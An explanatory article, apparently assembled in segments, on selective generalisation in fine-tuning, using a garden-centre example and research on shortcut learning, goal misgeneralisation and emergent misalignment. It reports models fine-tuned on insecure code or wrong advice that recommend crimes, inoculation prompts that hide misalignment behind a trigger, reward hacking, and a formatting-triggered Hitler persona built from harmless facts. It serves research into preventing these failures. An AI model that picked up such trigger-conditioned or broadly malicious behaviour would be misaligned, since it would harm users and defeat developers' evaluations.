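# Whether gradient-based training can reinforce desired generalisations without reinforcing undesired ones

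## What is being asked, and how an answer is measured

Gradient-based training is the standard way to make a neural network do something new. A developer gives the network examples to imitate, or scores the network's attempts, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until it does better. These adjustments also change what the network does on inputs that are not in the training data. Developers mostly want this, because nobody can write an example for every question a language model will be asked. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues for this reason that good behaviour has to carry over to situations nobody trained for. Faults carry over in the same way. A model that imitates a set of examples may become more useful but also pick up a bad habit that runs through them, and then show that habit on quite different subjects.

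Researchers use "desired trait" for the behaviour that the developer wants the model to learn from the data, and "undesired trait" for the behaviour in the same data that the model should not learn. Selective generalisation means learning and generalising the desired trait without the undesired one. Whether gradient-based training can do this, and with what trade-offs, is an open question.

### How training changes a model

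Suppose a garden centre wants a chat assistant and has 5,000 old letters in which one employee answered customers' questions. She gave the Latin name of every plant, and the owner would like the assistant to do the same. She also never contradicted a customer, even one who was plainly wrong, and the owner would rather the assistant didn't copy that.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token by multiplying and adding with numbers called weights. A current model has billions of weights, and changing them can change its answer to the same question about lavender.

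The loss is a single number for how badly the model predicts the training text. For a letter *y* that answers a request *x* it is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), so the less probable the model thought the employee's actual words, the higher the loss. If the model expected a full stop after "lavender" and she wrote "(*Lavandula angustifolia*)", that sentence costs a lot. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient update moves all the trained weights a small step the other way:

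new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Training repeats the update on one small batch of letters after another, hundreds or thousands of times. The formula does not include the owner's wishes. Latin names and agreement both make the letters easier to predict, so both lower the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this procedure to an existing model, training it to imitate given answers. The garden centre would start with a model that can already write English and give some information about plants, then fine-tune it on the letters.

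In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies instead of letters. Each reply gets a reward, which is a numerical score, and the updates make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The garden centre might let customers give each reply one to five stars. If customers like being agreed with, they will give more stars to replies that agree with them, and the undesired trait will now come from the reward.

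On-policy data are training outputs that the model produced, such as the replies the customers rated. The employee's letters are off-policy because the model didn't write them. On-policy data are also used outside reinforcement learning. For example, the owner could collect the assistant's own replies, throw out the bad ones and fine-tune on the rest.

Many experiments on this subject train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix *W*, the developer trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The garden centre could keep its adapter in a separate file and detach it to get the original model back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained rank-32 adapters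 on 5,000 examples for models with 27 to 32 billion weights.

Generalisation is how the assistant then responds to messages unlike those in the letters. If someone asks about a robin on the lawn, it may add the Latin name, *Erithacus rubecula*, which the owner will probably like. It may also agree with a customer who says that a double dose of painkillers is harmless, even though the letters contain nothing about painkillers.

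In a 2025 experiment reported in *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some examples the user asked the assistant to confirm a proposed answer, which was always correct, so the assistant always confirmed it. The model got better at these problems and at remainder calculations, which the data never mentioned. It also more often confirmed users' false claims about other mathematics and, to a smaller degree, about capital cities and medicine. Ignorance does not explain this, because the researchers counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked plainly. The problem came from the assistant agreeing every time a user proposed an answer, although no single example was sycophantic. The size of the effect is less certain because it varied a good deal between runs.

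### Older forms of the question

Researchers studied the same difficulty in image classifiers and game-playing agents between 2020 and 2022. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could classify every picture correctly by either shape or position. It learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and once the positions varied it did no better than guessing. In reinforcement learning, this kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only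 reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran expertly past the obstacles to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made this failure much less common. In a replication by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

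The newer problem differs in two ways. First, as Azarbal and colleagues point out, shortcut research mostly looked at failures inside the intended task, whereas a language model trained on arithmetic can give bad answers about medicine. Second, the shortcut example has a correct rule to aim for, since a star is a star wherever it appears, but an assistant's task may not. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the data used to turn a language model into an assistant show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop. For example, the garden centre's letters do not settle whether its assistant should give Latin names to a child, and the owner may never have thought about it.

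### Three questions in one

Part of the dispute is about whether undesired generalisations arise by default, when a developer trains in the ordinary way and takes no precautions. This has to be established case by case. They did arise in the arithmetic experiment, and in a more alarming one at OpenAI. Researchers there fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was "Rob a bank". This is an instance of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully across many subjects. Broad generalisation can also be welcome. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites work in which training on specific good traits made models better behaved across many tests, though it adds that training in good values can have unexpected side effects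 too. The outcome also depends on more than the fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning and got different values, because the models had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

Suppose next that the owner has read the letters and knows exactly what is wrong with them. He could keep the agreeableness out by correcting or deleting the bad letters, which is the obvious choice when it takes little work, but often it takes a lot. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the difficulty and expense of better oversight as the reason for trying to control what a model learns even from flawed data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which most examples show both traits. Filtering then leaves only a small clean remainder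 and removes most of the Latin names along with the flattery. The developer needs a way to train on the flawed letters so that the model learns one trait without the other.

The problem is hardest when nobody has identified the undesired trait. For example, the owner may not have noticed that the employee never contradicts anyone, or the employee may have some odder habit that no reader would spot. Murray and colleagues found such patterns in real training data, where they were "often invisible to developers yet salient to models". A method that requires a description of the undesired trait cannot be used in these cases.

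### Retention and suppression

To say how well a method works, a researcher needs two numbers. Retention is how much of the desired trait survives the method, and suppression is how much of the undesired trait it prevents. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, fix both scales by comparison with three other models: the original before any fine-tuning, a model fine-tuned on clean data that show only the desired trait, and a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the mixed data. If *D* is how often a model shows the desired trait and *U* how often it shows the undesired one, then

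retention = [*D*(method) − *D*(original)] / [*D*(clean) − *D*(original)]

suppression = [*U*(mixed) − *U*(method)] / [*U*(mixed) − *U*(original)]

In one of their set-ups, the desired trait is answering in French and the undesired trait is emergent misalignment. The mixed data are reckless advice on extreme sports, translated into French. As an invented example, suppose the original model never answers in French or gives a misaligned answer, the clean model answers in French 90% of the time, and the mixed model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time. A method that yields 72% French answers and 10% misaligned answers then has a retention of 0.8 and a suppression of 0.75.

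Neither retention nor suppression means much alone. A model trained with a learning rate of zero learns nothing, which gives perfect suppression. Riché and colleagues call this a common confound, and it is why a test needs a desired trait as well as an undesired one. To choose between variants of a method, they use a score that, in the terms above, equals retention plus suppression minus one. A model that learned nothing scores 0, and so does one that fully learned both the desired and undesired traits. The French example scores 0.55.

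Their other confound arises when the desired trait is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice when asked about medicine, and the undesired trait is a broader version of it, such as misalignment on every other subject. (Researchers set this up deliberately as a test case.) Any method that stops all generalisation will then score well, because the desired trait doesn't need to generalise, but developers usually want good behaviour to spread. One of the two experiments by Azarbal and colleagues had this narrow form, and a KL penalty, an added training cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's, outperformed more elaborate methods. Riché and colleagues chose pairs of traits that both generalise, and in their comparison the KL penalty did worst of the established methods. The two groups computed the penalty on different kinds of text, so the choice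 of traits may not explain the whole reversal. It is still worth checking, for any reported success, whether the desired trait needed to generalise.

*D* and *U* usually come from another language model acting as judge. For emergent misalignment, Riché and colleagues asked each model 48 fixed questions ten times, had the judge rate every answer from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 70 for harmfulness and above 50 for coherence. Such judges can overcount misalignment. The blog post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes models fine-tuned on ordinary datasets. One of them, trained on fantasy stories, drifted into fiction when asked serious questions, and the judge counted this as misalignment. The post distinguishes bad answers on the subject of the training data, spillover of that subject into open-ended questions, and a general shift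 towards a malicious character, and calls only the last "emergent". The measured rates fell when the judge's prompt explained these distinctions.

Suppression can also mislead when the target behaviour requires more than the absence of the undesired trait. If an assistant stops agreeing with mistaken customers but never corrects them, it has lost the undesired trait but is still not very helpful. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about false claims in general.

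Much depends, too, on the prompt under which the researcher takes the measurement. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, showed that if every training example carries the same fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one, the model may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. Test it without the prompt and the undesired trait seems to have gone. Some of the desired trait may have gone with it. Africa and Holmes therefore report two figures where others report one. Leakage is how much of the undesired trait appears under prompts that do not ask for it. The trigger rate is how often misaligned answers appear when a user types the instruction from training, or something close to it. A method can do well on leakage and badly on the trigger rate, which means that the trait is still in the model and a user can bring it back. (Their retention is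 a plain percentage of answers, so it does not compare directly with the ratio above.)

All these measures require someone to have named the undesired trait, because otherwise there is no *U* to score and no suppression to compute. Work on unnamed traits has to test something else, such as whether anyone can tell from the data what a model will pick up. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built material for this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searching automatically for datasets that read like ordinary training data but produce a behaviour that a human reader would not expect. They collected 6,575 of these datasets across eight behaviours. Leading language models predicted the side effects better than people did, which is encouraging for screening data before training. But Ye and colleagues picked the eight behaviours beforehand, so their collection cannot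 show how many side effects nobody has thought to look for.

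## Why a gradient update changes more than the behaviour it was computed on

A language model uses the same weights for every reply. When a garden centre trains its assistant on a letter about lavender, the update changes weights that the assistant also uses to answer questions about painkillers. We can roughly estimate how much the answers about painkillers will change with a short calculation.

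### One step, seen from another input

Take a model with a single numerical output *f*(*x*) and train it on one input *x* with target *y*. The algebra is simplest with a squared loss, ½(*y* − *f*(*x*))², in place of the logarithmic loss of language models. Write ∇*f*(*x*) for the list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the output rises as that weight goes up. The gradient of the loss is then −(*y* − *f*(*x*)) ∇*f*(*x*), and one update with learning rate η changes the weights by

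Δ*w* = η (*y* − *f*(*x*)) ∇*f*(*x*)

For a different input *x*′, a small change in the weights alters the output by about ∇*f*(*x*′) · Δ*w*. The dot stands for a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Putting the first formula into the second gives

change in *f*(*x*′) ≈ η × (*y* − *f*(*x*)) × [∇*f*(*x*′) · ∇*f*(*x*)]

The learning rate and the error, *y* − *f*(*x*), are the same whatever *x*′ is. Only the dot product differs between a question about painkillers and a question about roses. It is large when both outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction, and zero when they depend on separate weights. It can also be negative, so that raising one output lowers the other. The developer chooses the learning rate and the target, but the dot product depends on how the network is already built. Theorists call the full table of these dot products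 the neural tangent kernel. The formula is a first-order approximation that holds for small steps, and the dot products change during training.

For a language model with loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), the same steps give a change in log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) of about η × [∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) · ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)]. Reinforcement learning adds one factor. In the basic policy-gradient method, the model produces a reply *y*, and the developer computes its advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the reward that the model gets on average for that request. Then

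change in log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η × *A* × [∇log *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) · ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*)]

In reinforcement learning, the advantage takes the place of the error in the gradient. Suppose a customer gives five stars to a reply that includes a plant's Latin name and also agrees with a mistake about pruning. The advantage is a single number that multiplies the whole gradient, so the weights behind the Latin name and the weights behind the agreement all move in the direction that makes this reply more likely, regardless of which of the two the customer liked. This is why people say that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the output, although that is slightly overstated.

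### Two features that always occur together

An invented example shows how this affects a desired and an undesired trait. The model is *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In the training data, the desired feature *x*₁ is always 1, the undesired feature *x*₂ is always 3, and the target is 1.

For a linear model, ∇*f*(*x*) is the input, here (1, 3). If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.05, the first error is 1, so the first step adds 0.05 to *w*₁ and 0.15 to *w*₂, and the output becomes 0.5. The remaining error halves with every step, and the weights settle at 0.1 and 0.3. The output is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, as required, but the undesired feature contributes 0.9 of it. Its weight and value are each three times those of the desired feature, so its contribution is nine times as large.

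The table shows the results of four remedies. The last two columns give the trained model's output when only one of the features is present.

| Training | Final weights *w*₁, *w*₂ | Desired feature alone | Undesired feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra example: undesired feature alone, target 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights (strength 10) | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
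| Mask on the undesired feature | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen 0.9 added in training, then removed | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The extra example works because only the weights 1 and 0 fit both examples, but gradient descent reaches them slowly. At the same learning rate, with both examples in every step, *w*₁ takes about 90 steps to pass 0.9, whereas ordinary training takes four steps to bring its output that close to the target.

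The penalty adds ½ × 10 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss. The error pushes the weights outwards along the line through (1, 3), and the penalty pulls them back along the same line, so their ratio never changes. A penalty on *w*₂ alone, however weak, would eventually bring *w*₁ to 1 and *w*₂ to 0, but the developer would have to know which weight to penalise. The developer also needs to know this to use the mask, which sets the gradient of *w*₂ to zero and leaves *w*₁ to remove the whole error. Gradient masking in real networks builds on this method.

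In the last row, the developer adds a fixed 0.9 to the output during training, to stand in for the undesired feature, and removes it afterwards. This leaves an error of only 0.1 to learn from, which the two features split 1 to 9 as before. The desired and undesired outputs both fall to a tenth of their former size. A lower learning rate and an early stop would have had the same effect.

That result depends on both features feeding one output, so it does not necessarily count against inoculation prompting, which also supplies the undesired trait during training by asking for it. Suppose the model instead has two outputs, one for Latin names and one for agreeing, each with its own weight and a target of 1. If the developer supplies a fixed 1 to the agreeing output, its error is zero and its weight stays at zero. The Latin-name output still has its full error, so its weight rises to 1. Once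 the developer removes the fixed 1, the model gives Latin names and does not agree.

Real traits probably lie between these two cases. Riché and colleagues use inoculation adapters, which are LoRA adapters that produce the undesired trait and stay frozen while a second adapter learns the task. The training loss starts lower with the frozen adapter attached, which fits the idea that less is left to learn. On average over nine set-ups, the simplest version suppressed the undesired trait strongly but retained less of the desired trait than inoculation prompting did. The frozen adapter therefore seems to reduce the gradient for the desired trait too, although the confidence intervals are wide.

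### Overlap inside trained networks

If spillover depends on shared weights, it should be possible to reduce it by changing how a network is organised before fine-tuning. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, using very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, and four solved examples in each prompt showed which task applied. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout. For the others, one task made up 90% of the data at first, and its share gradually fell to half.

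The researchers then fine-tuned each network to refuse one task and keep doing the other, which made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples. In the networks trained on the even mixture, refusal spread to the task they should have kept doing, especially early in fine-tuning. The networks that started with an uneven mixture mostly refused only the intended task. To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second attention block's output with its average. Accuracy in the evenly trained networks fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks had relied on that block. In the unevenly trained networks, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last.

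This is good evidence that spillover occurs between behaviours that rely on the same parts of the network, at least in a two-layer network. One weakness is that only 22 of the 100 evenly trained networks had learned both tasks well enough to be included in the comparison, while all 100 of the other networks had.

Large models offer only indirect evidence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 32 billion weights on narrow sets of bad answers and recorded their internal states on various prompts before and after. Fine-tuning shifted the internal states for training prompts and unrelated test questions in similar directions. In one of their two measurements, the shifts were more alike for questions whose internal representations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. The first-order formula would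 lead one to expect this pattern, but they compared internal states and did not compute the dot products.

### What the training data leave open

Any pair of weights with *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 fits the two-feature data perfectly, including (0.1, 0.3), (1, 0) and (−2, 1). When the desired feature appears alone, these pairs give outputs of 0.1, 1 and −2 respectively. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Two functions that agree on every training input have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which one training reaches. That must depend on the network's bias, meaning its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, or on information that the developer adds.

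In the example, every update is a multiple of (1, 3), so a model that starts from zero has to end at 0.1 and 0.3. A model that starts at 1 and 0 already has zero loss, so it never moves. A language model's starting weights come from its earlier training, which helps explain how Li and colleagues could give two models identical fine-tuning and get different values. Both remedies that reached 1 and 0 relied on added information about which feature was undesired.

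A reward also under-determines what a model does on inputs outside its training data, which is the starting point of *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023). *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an older thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every position right by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only chess helps in a game without arrows. Pezeshki and colleagues add that following the arrows would do no harm if the network also learned chess. That is true if the goal is a good chess player, but the extra lesson could do harm if it is to agree with customers about painkillers.

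Real datasets are rarely this uniform. The employee may have corrected a customer in a few of her 5,000 letters, in which case a model that always agrees has a slightly higher loss than one that doesn't. The outcome then depends on whether there is enough such evidence to overcome the network's bias.

### Which features gradient descent picks up

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues extended the idea to strong and weak features in networks trained with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that language models use. Under this loss, an example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right answer. If a strong feature makes the model confident early, little gradient is left for learning anything else from that example. They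 proved that, in very wide networks with two features whose learning is coupled, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the two-feature example, raising the undesired value from 3 to 10 similarly cuts the desired feature's share of the output from 10% to about 1%, but the cause there is just that the two features always occur together.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested a general remedy by training a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured pictures. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but in only 10% of the test pictures. Shape could match at most 75% of the labels, because a quarter of them were deliberately wrong. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale pictures. The researchers then penalised the size of the network's outputs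 instead of its weights, which keeps the network from becoming so confident about colour that it stops learning shape. This raised accuracy to 68.4%.

The network had gained the desired feature, but it had still learned the colour rule. On pictures with colour and no digit, it was right 9.4% of the time, the same as the ordinary network. The result therefore doesn't show selective learning without outside information, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. The training set also contained many pictures in which colour and shape disagreed. In the two-feature example, where the features never disagree, a penalty on the output leaves the split at 1 to 9. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at test performance, which they acknowledge a developer usually can't do.

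Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied the simplicity of features rather than their strength. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using it needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one test, they stacked a handwritten 0 on a picture of a car, and a 1 on a truck. Either half was enough to classify the picture, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. When both halves were present, four standard networks relied entirely on the digits, and shuffling the vehicles between pictures did not change their answers.

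The networks relied on a simple feature even when complex ones predicted the labels better. In an artificial dataset, one simple feature could predict 95% of labels and several complex features could each predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, although they could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. Training several networks and combining their answers did not bring in the complex features, and neither did training on deliberately perturbed inputs.

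Later work generalised the result. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reported that simplicity bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with a single hidden layer.

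Training can also favour the desired trait. If the values in the two-feature example are swapped, so that the desired feature is 3 and the undesired one is 1, ordinary training gives 0.9 of the output to the desired feature. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the strongest features are the right ones. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that misleading features tend to be simple. For an assistant's habits, it is not obvious how to judge whether agreeing is simpler than giving Latin names.

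Earlier work had found that supervised fine-tuning favours extractable features, which are those a small classifier can quickly learn to detect from the model's internal state. Cruz and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning does too. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for continuing film reviews positively when the prompt contained a target feature and negatively when it didn't. A second, spurious feature usually accompanied the target. In one version, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

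When the two features always appeared together in training, the model tended to rely on the more extractable one. Counterexamples, in which the spurious feature appeared without the target, could correct this. The easiest targets needed none, while others needed counterexamples to make up 1% or 5% of the data before the model stopped being misled by the spurious feature. One target that was very hard to extract needed 50%, so the 2% of levels that largely corrected the CoinRun agent can't be taken as a general rule.

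Even with these counterexamples, in most of the tasks the model still did badly on prompts that contained the target alone, a combination it had never seen. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned separate responses to the combinations in the training data. A linear model with two weights cannot do this, so the extra example looks more reliable in the table than it would be in a large network. The experiment was also limited because it covered one pair of features at a time, and the researchers left out training runs that failed on the simplest prompts.

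### What a reward reinforces

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the weights, and that reinforcement learning is therefore misdescribed when people say, as they often do, that it teaches an agent to want reward. In his example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is computing things about rubbish and nothing about the button, so the updates strengthen its recognition and handling of rubbish but no computation about the button. Turner expects trained agents to care mainly about things that went along with reward in training, and about reward itself secondarily at most. He added a note in 2023 that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

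Turner argues that training selects as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward as it does for reward itself. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for collecting reward and for reaching red objects. This is the underspecification argument again, and it defeats the objection that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents that collect a lot of it. But it does not rule out reward-seeking. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), reward-seeking, a collection of context-dependent habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that scores highly in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published the model on its blog, uses "motivation" only as a device for predicting what a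 system will do. The differences between these motivations matter after training because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment".

Another objection concerns the mechanism. Turner first claimed in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, he withdrew this as not true in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The linear model shows why the first claim fails. Let *f* determine the probability of an action through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). If the model takes the action and receives an advantage *A*, each weight changes by η*A*(1 − *p*) times the value of its feature. The weight's current size affects this change only through *p*. A feature with a weight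 of zero, which had no influence on the decision, therefore gets the same increase in weight as an equally active feature that did influence it.

In deep networks, existing computations have an advantage. Suppose a signal *x* passes through two weights, *u* and then *v*, and contributes *uvx* to the output. The gradient of the output is *vx* for *u* and *ux* for *v*. If both weights are zero, neither changes, while a path that is already strong gets large updates. But the update can also strengthen connections that had little to do with the rewarded action.

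Training on many tasks at once poses a more serious challenge. Suppose ten tasks each have target 1 and a feature of their own, and all ten share one further feature. Every feature has the value 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the shared feature a weight of 10/11 and each of the others 1/11. On an eleventh task, the shared feature alone would produce an output of 0.91. That feature could stand for careful reading of the question, which developers hope will generalise, or for working out what will score well, in which case the model learns to seek reward on new tasks too. Turner concedes that a broad range of tasks may reinforce reward-based thinking in this way, though he notes that training selects equally strongly for the rewarded activities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives another reason to take reward-seeking seriously, which is that it is a simple goal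 and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning.

The two positions differ over whether the model is already thinking about reward while it trains. Turner's robot isn't, and in the ten-task example a feature that is never active would gain no weight. A language model's training data includes a lot about how language models are trained, so the model could plausibly start to reason about its score early on. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse that case.

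If training reinforces whichever motivation is active, a developer might try to choose that motivation. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes making a comparatively harmless motivation prominent before reinforcement learning begins. When a faulty reward signal then rewards cheating, gradient descent might strengthen that motivation instead of a more dangerous one. The developer would still need a way to tell which motivation led the model to cheat, since the cheating could look the same in either case.

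## Insecure code: narrow fine-tuning that changes a model broadly

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary Python help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

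A reader could easily miss the flaws in the examples. The researchers removed all comments from the code, checked the variable names and filtered out mentions of security. In their published replies to *Nature*'s referees (*Peer Review File*), they note that the words "kill" and "exploit" never occur. "Payload" occurs five times in the 6,000 examples, always inside a routine function call.

The researchers measured the effect by repeatedly asking the model eight free-form questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting one as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on the eight questions and 6% on another 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably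 the better guide, since the eight questions were a selection.

The effect was weaker in the other models tested in the original study. One referee put their rates of misaligned answers on the 48 questions at around 3% or less. The researchers responded with results for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, which gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o.

### What the controls rule out

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested at OpenAI whether fine-tuning on any code would cause broad misalignment. They had GPT-4o write both a correct and an insecure answer to the original requests. Training on the insecure answers caused broad misalignment, but training on the correct ones did not.

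Another control in the original experiment kept the flawed code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. In the loss −log *p*(*y* | *x*), only the request *x* differs, so learning to produce the code *y* cannot by itself cause the broad change. One referee took this as evidence that fine-tuning in effect strengthens the motive that an answer suggests in its context. Giving flawed code to someone who doesn't know about the flaw suggests malice, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it does not.

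Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast in judged answers. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on the same two datasets. The models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational dataset did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Misalignment was rare in all of them, so the result may show only that the contrast needs a more capable model.

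Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained a "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests. It behaved very differently from the insecure-code model, so a loss of refusals doesn't explain the result. Showing the model insecure code in its prompt, without any training, did not produce the effect. Training on a second dataset, in which the assistant continued lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations, also caused misalignment. Training on similar lists that a model had written under a harmless instruction, or under none, did not have this effect.

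### The referees' objections

One referee recommended publication, but another still had substantial reservations after two rounds of review. The second referee thought the result unsurprising because earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's internal state controls refusal, so a narrow dataset that weakens that direction should make the model stop refusing on every subject. The researchers replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. The jailbroken control supports their reply.

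The same referee doubted that the educational control reveals anything about inferred motives. The model might simply learn to associate the flawed code with a strong cue, the mention of a security class, so that the behaviour does not spread to prompts without it. The researchers cited misalignment from other datasets and some findings about models' internal states, but neither tests this possibility directly. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) seems to strengthen the objection. It reports that inoculation prompting, which works much like the educational request, can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training context.

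Wang and colleagues have shown fairly convincingly that the effect is not peculiar to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned whichever field was used, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded bad answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something the model already represents.

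The researchers replied to criticism of their small question sets and their use of a language model as judge by saying that exact rates matter little when the aim is to show that the effect exists. That is reasonable for the original claim, but exact rates do matter when comparing two methods of prevention, because suppression is a ratio of such rates.

Emergent misalignment seems to differ from goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent ran competently to the end of each level, so it makes sense to describe it as having a goal. Betley, Tan and colleagues see no such consistent aim in their models, whose harmful answers vary widely and seem to serve no purpose. In one test, whether the model stood to gain or lose points made no important difference.

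### Harmless data can have the same kind of effect

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model broadly even when the training data contains no harmful examples for a developer to find and remove. In one case from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a 19th-century name that is no longer used. The model then behaved on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said there were 38 US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

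A worse result came from a dataset of 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and not enough to identify him on its own. The model fine-tuned on them took on the character of Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In a variant, the researchers gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with examples of ordinary, good behaviour, which made up 97% of the data. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used the formatting.

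Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment with Bayes' rule, as a rough analogy for what training does:

P(behaviour | data) ∝ P(data | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

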